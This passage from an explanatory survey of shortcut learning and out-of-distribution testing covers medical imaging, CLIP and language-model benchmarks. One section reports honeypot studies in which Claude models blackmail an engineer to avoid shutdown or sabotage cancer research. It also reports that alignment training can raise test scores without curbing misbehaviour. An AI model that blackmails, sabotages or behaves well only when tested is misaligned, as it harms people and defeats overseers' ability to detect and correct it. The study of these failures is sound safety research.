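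The prediction can also be too high. Shuffling destroys any shortcut that depends on shape or position, such as how a patient stands in front of the scanner, so the method misses the shortcut if it does not also affect the overall mix of pixel values. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest hiding the real signs in another way instead of shuffling, such as covering the lungs, but then the tester again needs some idea of where to look.

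Another approach is to train a model too simple to learn the intended solution. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) argues that a hard problem is unlikely to have an easy solution, so a simple model's success is reason to suspect a shortcut. On a version of Colored MNIST, a single-layer classifier came within 3 percentage points of ResNet-56, a much deeper network. The deep network had relied on colour, scoring 99.9 percent on coloured digits but only 38.4 percent on ordinary ones.

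The simple model can also help identify the affected images. In another experiment, the researchers added a small coloured line or a faint noise pattern to 30 percent of the training images. They could tell the altered images from the rest with more than 90 percent accuracy by using a simple network's confidence in each image's correct label. With a deep network's confidence, they reached only 70 percent, the same accuracy they would get by calling every image unaltered.

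Dagaev and colleagues assume that all shortcuts are simple. The COVID-19 networks may be a counterexample, since recognising a patient's position in an X-ray probably takes more than a single layer. The warning can also be false, because some tasks really are easy. A single-layer classifier, for example, gets about 92 percent of the digits right on ordinary MNIST, without colours. It is also unclear how small the difference between the two models has to be before a developer should worry.

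A tester who suspects a particular property of the images can build a detector for it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) did this for contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray equipment and are hard to separate from signs of disease. The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays in half and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could not use signs of disease, because the images showed none.

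Each detector then had to pass two tests on a set of COVID-19 X-rays that the researchers had good reason to think free of these shortcuts. On the original images, it had to fail to separate infected from uninfected patients, with an AUC close to 0.5. After the researchers planted the shortcut, it had to separate them almost perfectly.

The certified detectors separated the two classes in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, with an AUC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test set but between 0.57 and 0.61 on three other datasets. A model trained on the dataset used for certification scored 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same three. The detectors had correctly identified the dataset whose model generalized worse, although COVIDx may contain other shortcuts that contributed to the drop.

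The researchers concluded that the three other datasets had no contrast or sharpness shortcut. The detectors' AUCs on these datasets ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, and some differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. These weak links exist but probably matter little. The detectors do not test for markers, age or anything else they were not trained to find.

These detectors examine the data rather than the model, as does a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes it as finding hidden biases in medical datasets. A developer can use such a tool before training a model, but whether the model learns a shortcut in the data depends on its design and training, as in the stars and moons example.

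Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looks for warning signs during training. He trained small networks on handwritten digits with a coloured pixel that indicated the answer, and recorded quantities such as the networks' confidence. He then used a simple predictor to forecast, from the previous 100 training steps, whether a lasting gap between accuracy with and without the pixel would open up within the next 200. The predictor was right 74 percent of the time on new training runs, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but only 58 percent on a different type of network. Monin also needed OOD data to train the predictor, although its inputs did not include them. The study shows that a signal exists in one artificial setting, but this is still far from a usable test.

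### Can a dataset be free of shortcuts?

If a dataset contained no shortcuts, an ordinary ID test would be enough, because a model could score highly only by learning the intended solution. Zhou and colleagues aimed for such a dataset in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. Their method, shortcut hull learning, takes a set of models that differ in which patterns they learn most easily and trains them all on the same data. Together, the models are supposed to reveal all the dataset's shortcuts, so that designers can then look for a dataset without any.

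Using a collection of models has a clear advantage over using a single low-capacity detector, because different models can find different shortcuts. But the collection will miss any shortcut that none of its models find. In the stars and moons example, a fully connected network learned to go by location, which a convolutional network could not have done. A collection of only convolutional networks would miss that shortcut, and the dataset might appear clean. Adding a fully connected network would fix this case, but no finite collection can show that a future model will not find a new shortcut.

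People also still have to decide what counts as a shortcut. If every model in the collection recognises waterbirds by the water, their agreement doesn't show whether the background is a shortcut or the intended feature. So it is more accurate to call such a dataset free of the shortcuts that a given set of models can learn, for a given intended solution. It would still be considerably better than most benchmarks, whose designers have checked for at most a few known cues.

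### Where suspects come from

Many testers look for suspected shortcuts with explanation methods, such as the saliency maps that DeGrave and colleagues used. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works when the user does not know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training images to produce models known to rely on them, then applied three kinds of explanation. One highlights influential parts of the input, another measures the influence of concepts that people can name, and the third ranks the most influential training examples.

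None of the three was effective when the user did not know about the artefact, and they did especially badly with artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Highlighting methods, such as saliency maps, also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may still detect unknown spurious correlations. DeGrave and colleagues' procedure is sensible given this dispute, since they used saliency maps to find candidate shortcuts and then tested some of them by editing the images.

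Other tools search a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its inputs. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by examples that belong to different classes but get the same prediction. If a model labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the shared feature may be the background. It could also be a real similarity between the birds, such as a long neck, so a person still has to identify it.

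*ShortKit-ML* collects 20 detection methods for medical images and tests 13 of them on artificial embeddings with planted differences between demographic groups, so the correct results are known in advance. These tests show whether a method can detect information about a group in an embedding. But a model can encode a patient's age without misusing it, as happened with the networks for effusion, so a tester who finds age in an embedding still has to test whether it affects the diagnosis.

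## Large pre-trained models with unknown training data

Most of the tests described so far involve models whose training data the tester can examine. The largest models are trained on text and images gathered across the web, and their developers rarely publish the full collection. Without it, a tester cannot show that an example differs in kind from the training data, so it becomes unclear what "out-of-distribution" means for these models.

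### Old tests and new training data

ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so sketches and badly blurred pictures were new to a model trained on it, but the web has plenty of both. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found images with noise, blur and weather effects similar to those applied by the corruption test ImageNet-C. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it is robust or because its training data included similar images.

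Their replacement test uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles, each a different picture of a similar colour, and another covers it with stickers. As evidence that these images are less familiar than those in ImageNet-C, the researchers report that models do worse on them and that they are farther from LAION, at about 70 compared with about 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections.

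Neither result proves that the images are new to a model. The researchers tuned each distortion so that either people or a standard model would do no better than chance at the highest strength, which guarantees some low scores. LAION can also contain thousands of images similar to those in a test set, even if the test set is far from LAION on average. The best models, all from 2025 or earlier, matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, so this test may not stay difficult for long either.

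### Has CLIP seen the test before?

Researchers have studied this problem most closely with CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and classifies a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best. It does far better than ImageNet-trained models on sketches and other unusual images. CLIP's training data are not public, but anyone can train the same kind of model on the public LAION dataset.

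Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, investigated whether CLIP performs well because its training images closely resemble the test images. About 3.1 percent of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, have near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69 percent of the duplicated sketches, but only 35 percent of those without a similar training image. This comparison does not establish that similarity caused the difference, since sketches that are widely copied online may also be clearer.

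The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between a test image t and a training image x, measured by comparing their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. For each test image, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set,

s*(t) = max s(t, x) over all x in ImageNet,

and deleted every LAION image for which s(t, x) was greater than s*(t). No test sketch then had a closer match in the new training data than it had in ImageNet.

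For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14 percent, so the similar images account for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that deleting the sketches that most resemble a test sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training data. To measure true OOD performance, they would have needed a near-perfect classifier to find every sketch in LAION, and it was not clear whether some images, such as tattoos, should count as sketches.

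A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues attempted this (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions (which include sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, and set the thresholds so that 98 percent of the images the classifiers selected from a validation set were of the right kind. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also found that at least 6.4 percent of the images left after the 2023 deletions were renditions.

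They then trained CLIP models on different mixtures of 57 million images each and removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

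Without renditions in its training data, CLIP did less than half as well on renditions, although it did slightly better on natural images. The classifiers had also discarded many ambiguous images, such as collages, but the second row suggests that their absence did not cause the drop. The model in that row was also trained without them, and it did about as well on renditions as the model trained on a random sample.

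The paper's conclusion that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalisation is too strong. CLIP does generalise to new styles, but much less than its original scores suggested. Guessing among hundreds of classes would give less than 1 percent accuracy, so 17.8 percent shows that CLIP can apply some of what it learns from photographs to drawings. Models that started with a larger number of natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

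The results of 2023 and 2024 are compatible if a model can recognise a sketch of a dog after seeing sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this by controlling which combinations of style and class appeared in the training sets. It found that models need a variety of styles in training to generalise this way. Even then they can fail, sometimes doing worse on classes missing from a style they have partly seen than on a style they have never seen.

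A sketch test is worse at detecting shortcuts if the model saw sketches in training. A line drawing shows the shape of a dog but not its fur, so a model that recognises dogs by their fur should fail on it. But a model that has seen many drawings can learn to use fur in photographs and outline in drawings. It would then pass the sketch test while still taking the shortcut on every photograph.

### What testers of language models can find out

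Testers of commercial language models usually have no public substitute for the training data, but they can search the web for their test questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 multiple-choice tests, searching Google for each question and using GPT-5 to judge whether it appeared in the results. It found 47 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, online.

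When the tool flagged a question, human annotators agreed 86 percent of the time, but it missed many questions that the annotators had found with ordinary search engines. A search can show that a question was probably in the training data, but failing to find a question online does not show that it is new, because the training data may still include it, perhaps in different words.

The word "distribution" keeps its old meaning in one situation, when a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, because the tester chooses those examples. If every review in the prompt that mentions flowers is positive, the tester can ask about a negative review that mentions them. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call such shortcuts "acquired" and distinguish them from the preferences that a model brings from its training. In one case they cite,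 GPT-4 (2023) had to decode messages in which every letter was shifted by a fixed number of places. It scored at least 50 percent for the three most common shifts and below 3 percent for all the others.

Testers increasingly look for shortcuts learned in training with methods that do not require examples the model has never seen. They withhold part of a problem, or change one fact in it and see whether the answer changes. They can also train their own model on data that contains a shortcut they planted.

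### Answering without the question

A partial-input test of a multiple-choice question gives the model only the choices, as Niven and Kao did with BERT. Models often still beat chance, and researchers have tended to attribute this to shortcuts in the choices.

Balepur and colleagues argue that this overstates the problem. Suppose the choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. But it might also notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it by choosing the recyclable item.

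To separate the two, they gave only the choices to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Each model chose an answer and guessed the missing question, and a judge model compared the guess with the original. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models' majority answer is right and the guessed question does not match. On TruthfulQA, the models got 83 percent of the answers right from the choices alone, but the tool reported shortcuts in only 6 percent of the questions. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time about whether the questions matched. Always giving the more common verdict would have agreed with them 64 percent of the time.

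The method can overcount shortcuts because it includes lucky guesses. If a model picked one of four choices at random and never guessed the question, the method would find shortcuts in about 25 percent of the questions. This makes its rates of 12 percent for the MMLU benchmark and 31 percent for HellaSwag hard to interpret. The method can also undercount shortcuts, because a model may "infer" a question that it remembers. Nearly half of TruthfulQA is online, so some of the drop from 83 to 6 percent may reflect memory instead of reasoning.

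A model may still use the question even when the choices contain a real shortcut. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right from the choices alone and 90 when it also sees the questions. At least 30 of its right answers depend on the question. For the other 60, the test does not show whether the model uses the question or relies on the choices alone.

BenchMarker's results for complete questions show no sign that models rely heavily on these shortcuts. Across the 12 tests, ten models averaged 73 percent accuracy on the questions with a reported shortcut and 77 percent on the rest. Removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. But those questions may be harder for other reasons, which could hide some benefit from the shortcuts. A contrast set tests for reliance more directly by keeping the choices and altering the problem so that a different choice is correct.

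### Changing the fact that matters

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five got it right consistently. The short distance is a salient cue for walking, and the need for the car is an unstated constraint.

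Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model could also answer "drive" without considering the car, because it favours the cautious option. That model would get full marks on a test made up only of questions with hidden constraints. Similarly, models could score well on VQA-CP by favouring answers that were rare in training.

The researchers therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, a small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer, for example by replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the best action. If p_A is the share of trials in which a model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, and p_R is the share when it does not, the model's selectivity is

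S = p_A − p_R.

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1, and a model that always chooses the cautious action has a selectivity of 0. The table gives scores, in percent, for five of the ten models as of July 2026.

| Model | Right when the constraint applies | Right when it does not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 88 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 83 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 90.8 |
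| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 69 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 61 | 70.5 |
| Human raters | 96 | 90 | 93.3 |

All ten models did worse when the constraint was absent. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the questions with a constraint but only fourth on the average score. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same people's judgements to decide which questions to keep.

This design largely avoids the problem of unknown training data. The two versions of a question differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, so they are usually about equally familiar to the model, and a change in the answer must come from the edit. A model that has memorised the viral question may still do better on the version with the constraint, but repeating the same answer doesn't help it on the other version.

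Models performed worst on constraints like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose the right action in 73 percent of trials with such constraints, compared with at least 92 percent for every other type. On average, models chose "drive" only 46 percent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

With seven open-weight models, the researchers could also measure the strength of the preference,

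s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did this for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. If the constraint alone decided the answer, s for the car wash would stay below 0 and hardly change with distance. Instead, every model's curve for the car wash had much the same shape as its curve for the coffee shop, shifted towards driving.

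For six of the models, the shift was too small to outweigh the short distance, and they recommended walking to the car wash. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the answer right, but it only weakly favoured walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. A model makes an error when it lets distance override the need for the car. A sloping curve alone is not an error, because a model can account for that need and still favour driving more strongly as the distance increases.

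Pairs can also show that an apparent remedy does not work. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, the share of questions it answered correctly all ten times on a separate benchmark rose from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. On the pairs, the instruction hardly changed its accuracy when the constraint applied, and made it 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose the cautious action when the constraint was absent.

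Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. A judge model told about the hidden constraint marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the constraint no longer applied. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the answer key every time.

These results show that the models' answers do not follow the constraint as closely as they should, but they do not show why. A model that chooses driving when walking would work may have learned that caution is usually safe, or that a question with an obvious answer is probably a trick. CORE-100 also forces a choice between two actions, whereas a model giving advice in its own words might ask what the errand is.

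### Planting a shortcut

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested planted shortcuts with small language models that evaluate arithmetic expressions and keep only the last digit of each result. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) gives 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7.

They compared chain-of-thought models with recursive models. A chain-of-thought model writes all its steps into one growing text and has access to everything it has written. A recursive model starts a fresh text for each sub-calculation and passes back only the result, so it has access only to the current step.

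The chain-of-thought model's accuracy was nearly 100 percent on calculations within the training range of lengths, but 24.5 percent on calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum training length. This ordinary OOD result does not show what the model had learned instead of the intended rule.

The researchers therefore built six pairs of training and OOD sets with a planted signal. In one pair, an intermediate result from deep in the calculation always equals the final answer in training, so the model can copy it. The OOD questions look the same, but the two numbers differ. The shortcut rate is the share of OOD questions on which the model gives the answer the signal predicts. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns of figures are for the chain-of-thought model.

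| Planted signal | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Shortcut rate | OOD accuracy of the recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result that the model can copy | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| A hidden intermediate value | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| A combination of distant results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| A combination of results near the answer | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| A combination weighted by position | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
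| Whether the answer is at an odd or even position | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

The shortcut rate is much more informative than the low OOD accuracy. Almost all of the errors in the first row matched the copied result, whereas only about one in nine would have if the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. In the fourth and fifth rows, the signal does not explain roughly 15 to 20 percent of the answers, so the model may have learned a slightly different rule there.

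Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for simple rules. Suppose a model has to recognise strings made up of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If no training string is longer than four characters, the only valid examples are 01 and 0011. Memorising those two strings may be simpler than learning to count, but a model that memorises them will reject 000111.

The recursive model had no access to the planted signals, so its success shows that hiding a cue prevents a model from using it, but not that the model would ignore the cue if it were visible. Both models had only six layers and learned from artificial data, so the experiment also cannot show how often large language models take such shortcuts. A tester could plant a signal in the data used to fine-tune a large model, even without knowing what data the model was trained on earlier. The shortcut rate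 would then reflect what the model learned from the fine-tuning data, not the shortcuts it had already learned from the web.

### Training on cases like the test

A similar gap between a test and wider behaviour can appear when developers train a model to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail him. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave.

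They first trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and does not give in. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

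Another dataset worked better. In its conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI never faces the dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this data, instead of 85 million, matched the best honeypot result, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit.

Once the training examples resembled the honeypots, the honeypots became an in-distribution test. As when developers tuned models to VQA-CP, the score improved without a matching improvement in what it was supposed to measure. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

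This resembles shortcut learning, but it does not prove that the model took a shortcut. Nobody identified an incidental feature, such as a typical plot or style of email, that triggered the good behaviour. The model may have learned a sound rule for one kind of situation and had too few examples to extend it to others. The result with the advice data also depended heavily on the quality of the responses, not only on the type of situation. An AI model had rewritten those responses to fit Anthropic's principles for Claude, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

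Examples of good behaviour can also fit more than one underlying rule. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. This is underspecification, as with D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers.

One result in *Teaching Claude Why* is closer to a direct shortcut test. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on the name, which has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Repeating the comparison before and after the honeypot training would show whether that training made the model more or less dependent on the name.

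## Combining the tests in an evaluation

OOD tests and direct shortcut tests have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. State the intended solution and the claim that the evaluation should support, because different claims need different test data.
2. List the suspected shortcuts, because most direct tests find only what the tester looks for.
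3. Check whether each suspected shortcut becomes weaker or reverses in the proposed OOD data, because a test cannot penalise a shortcut that still works.
4. Keep the ID test, because a low OOD score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model does on familiar data.
5. Run the same trained model on several shifts, because a single shift often changes many things at once and retraining can hide a loss.
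6. Inspect subsets and predicted labels, because an average can hide a failure. If the relevant subsets are unknown, a search such as OODSelect can suggest some.
7. Confirm the cause with a direct test, because harder examples or different labelling rules can also lower a score. For a partly relevant attribute such as age, ShorT is an option.
8. Report what the evaluation did not test, because readers may otherwise assume that the model passed.

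The evaluator should complete the first three steps before seeing any OOD scores. Two datasets always differ in many ways, so after a failure it is easy to pick one difference as the cause.

### Fake news in Urdu

In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that covers 100 languages, to label Urdu news articles as real or fake. He used two collections, Ax-to-Grind with 10,083 articles and Notri-Fact with 13,388, each about half fake. The classifier receives only the text, so it cannot check whether a report is true. At most, it can learn how fabricated news tends to be written. The claim to test is that it recognises such writing in articles from other sources.

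Article length is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In Notri-Fact, both classes average between 160 and 170 words, so the link between length and label almost disappears. A classifier trained on Ax-to-Grind that relies on length should therefore do badly on Notri-Fact. It should label nearly everything fake, because Notri-Fact's articles are closer in length to the fake articles in its training data than to the real ones.

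But the collections also differ in topic and format. Ax-to-Grind's most frequent words include "Trump" and "president", while Notri-Fact's include "team", "match" and "film". Each Notri-Fact text also combines a headline with the article body.

| Training data | Test data | Reported F1 | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | Ax-to-Grind (ID) | 0.929 | 92.9 |
| Notri-Fact | Notri-Fact (ID) | 0.954 | 95.3 |
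| Ax-to-Grind | Notri-Fact (OOD) | 0.005 | 50.1 |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind (OOD) | 0.771 | 77.3 |

The ID scores show that each classifier had learned something that works on its own collection. The reverse transfer, from Notri-Fact to Ax-to-Grind, helps rule out the possibility that the collapse happened because Notri-Fact's labels were mostly wrong or followed completely different rules. A classifier trained on such labels could hardly get 77 percent of Ax-to-Grind right.

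### What the predicted labels show

The classifier trained on Ax-to-Grind labeled 13,350 of the Notri-Fact articles (99.7 percent) as fake and 38 as real, although 6,711 were fake and 6,677 were real. Reliance on length would produce this pattern, which the accuracy of 50.1 percent alone would not have revealed.

Haroon reports the result as a "macro F1" of 0.005, which cannot be right for these predictions. The F1 score for one class is

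F1 = 2 × correct predictions of the class / (all predictions of the class + actual members of the class),

and macro F1 is the average over the classes. The reported accuracy implies that about 17 of the 38 "real" predictions were correct. The two scores are then

F1 for "real" = 2 × 17 / (38 + 6,677) ≈ 0.005

F1 for "fake" = 2 × 6,690 / (13,350 + 6,711) ≈ 0.667,

so macro F1 is about 0.34. The published figure fits the F1 of the "real" class alone. Two of the paper's results for English fake news, 0.006 and 0.251, have a similar problem. Accuracy was about 50 percent in both cases, and on roughly balanced data macro F1 cannot then fall much below a third.

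The error affects the argument as well as the table. Haroon reasons that an ordinary failure to generalise would give an F1 of about 0.50, and that only a model that has learned a single rule unrelated to meaning could score 0.005. But anything that makes a classifier give almost the same answer every time would produce these numbers.

One such cause is a badly placed threshold. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of tests for childhood pneumonia, notes that a model can still rank cases well on new data while its old threshold leads to poor decisions. The Urdu classifier might likewise have scored fake articles higher than real ones, with both above the threshold for "fake". Fewer than half of its 38 "real" predictions were correct, so they offer little support for this explanation, but an AUC for all the articles would settle the question.

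### Was length the cause?

To measure the effect of length, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words and retrained the classifier. Its F1 on Ax-to-Grind fell from 0.929 to 0.922, a difference of about 14 articles in a test set of roughly 2,000. He concludes that length had inflated the in-distribution score only slightly, but still names length as the root cause of the collapse on Notri-Fact.

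Both statements could be true, because a classifier may rely on length when it is available and do almost as well with other cues when it is not. But the experiment does not show that this happened. The 50-word limit leaves some of the cue in place, since real articles average 35 words and a text that reaches 50 is still more likely to be fake. The limit also changed fewer than half the articles, because the median article has only 39 tokens, or roughly 31 words. A minority of very long articles must therefore account for much of the difference in average length. And Haroon tested the retrained classifier only on Ax-to-Grind, not on Notri-Fact, where the failure occurred.

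His other experiments give more reason for doubt. A classifier trained on WELFake, a collection of English news, also gave nearly all the articles in another collection the same label. WELFake's fake articles are longer on average, but the classifier received only the first 256 tokens of articles that averaged 1,127, so its input reflected little of that difference.

In a third task, the model learned to detect irony in tweets, where ironic and other tweets have almost exactly the same average length. Haroon reports in the results section that this classifier, too, repeatedly gave nearly all the posts from a debate forum a single label, but lists as a limitation that a technical error prevented the experiment from being completed. If the reported result holds, near-constant answers can arise even when length barely helps predict the label in training.

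More OOD tests could distinguish reliance on length from reliance on topic. The table shows what two hypothetical classifiers would do on balanced sets of Urdu articles. One relies on length, and the other labels articles on unfamiliar topics as fake.

| Test articles | Relies on length | Calls unfamiliar topics fake |
|---|---|---|
| Long, about sport and film | Nearly all "fake" | Nearly all "fake" |
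| Short, about sport and film | Mostly "real" | Nearly all "fake" |
| Long, about politics | Nearly all "fake" | A mixture |
| Short, about politics | Mostly "real" | A mixture |

Notri-Fact is closest to the first row, where the two classifiers behave alike.

A direct test would change the length of the articles and keep the original classifier. The evaluator could cut Notri-Fact articles to 100, 50 and 35 words and record how many the classifier labels fake at each length. If the share falls steadily for both real and fake articles, length is the likely cause. Cutting also removes content, so the evaluator could also lengthen texts by joining several short real reports from Ax-to-Grind. If the classifier labels the individual reports real but the joined text fake, the extra length is a better explanation than the content. To control for the abrupt changes of subject in the joined text,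 the evaluator could join fragments of several reports into a text of ordinary length.

Until someone runs such a test, the results show only that the classifier's ID score does not carry over to Notri-Fact. Length is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. An evaluator should also report that the study used one model, one random seed and only one other Urdu collection, whose labelling is poorly documented. It is also unclear whether the ID and OOD scores come from the same trained model. According to the text, the transfer tests reused the saved classifiers, which were trained on 80 percent of the articles, but the list of experiments gives the full collection as training data.

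Haroon recommends that researchers always report an ID score, a score on at least one other collection and a test that controls for length. He also wants anyone who publishes a collection to state the average length of each class. Those averages would have revealed length as a possible shortcut before any training, but controlling for length alone would miss other cues. In ISOT, another of his English collections, all the real articles come from Reuters. Even simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored a perfect 1.000 there, and the publisher's style is a more obvious possible explanation than length.

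### External or local validation in medicine

Medical researchers have long had a standard OOD test, external validation. *From bedside to bench*, a review of clinical prediction research, calls it essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed, but says such studies remain relatively rare. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) also describes it as often neglected. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders*, most studies of models for detecting voice-box diseases report only internal validation. In some studies that also tested on external data, accuracy and sensitivity were about 10 to 30 percentage points lower on that data.

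One successful external validation is not enough either. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a model's performance will vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) draw a more radical conclusion in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They observe that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as its procedures, and perhaps should not generalise. They would want to know how a model could predict readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients and their care differ so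 much.

Under one proposal, every hospital would validate a model on its own data before using it, and repeat the check regularly. The hospital would first test the model on past records. It would then run the model in "silent mode", recording its predictions and comparing them with what happened to the patients, and fine-tune it on the data collected. Local checks can also show how staff respond to the predictions, which affects whether the model is useful.

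The proposal is a two-page argument and reports no new experiment. It has a clear advantage over external validation because the test data come from the place where the model will be used. However, it has a weakness in detecting shortcuts that Youssef and colleagues do not discuss. Once a hospital has fine-tuned a model on local data, a test on more local data from the same period is an in-distribution (ID) test. If the hospital uses one scanner for its sickest patients, fine-tuning can teach the model to recognise the scanner, and this shortcut will raise the model's score on the local test.

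| Problem | External validation | Recurring local validation |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut works only at the training hospitals | Usually lowers the score | Lowers the score at first, but fine-tuning may replace it with a local shortcut |
| A shortcut works at most hospitals, such as chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung | May go unnoticed | May go unnoticed |
| A shortcut stops working when the hospital buys a new scanner | Goes unnoticed unless the external data include such a scanner | Lowers the score at the next check |
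| Staff ignore or misread the predictions | Goes unnoticed | Becomes visible if the hospital also studies how staff use them |

Other researchers want to keep external validation. *TRIAGE*, a proposed framework for assessing clinical AI, treats it as a primary safety requirement and calls for separate results from each site rather than only a pooled average. It argues that success at several centres is stronger evidence that a model has learned signs of disease. This argument holds for shortcuts specific to one hospital, but the COVID-19 X-ray study warned that a shortcut can also work at another hospital.

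*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the middle position that validation should match the intended use. A hospital that builds a model for itself may need only internal and local validation, followed by a silent trial, to establish how well it performs there. Validation across institutions matters more if other hospitals will use the model. This seems the most sensible rule, since the two methods test different claims. A company that wants to sell a model to a hundred hospitals cannot support its claim with data from one, and a hospital cannot infer from a good average over the other 99 how well the model will do on its own patients.

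### What guidelines and regulators ask for

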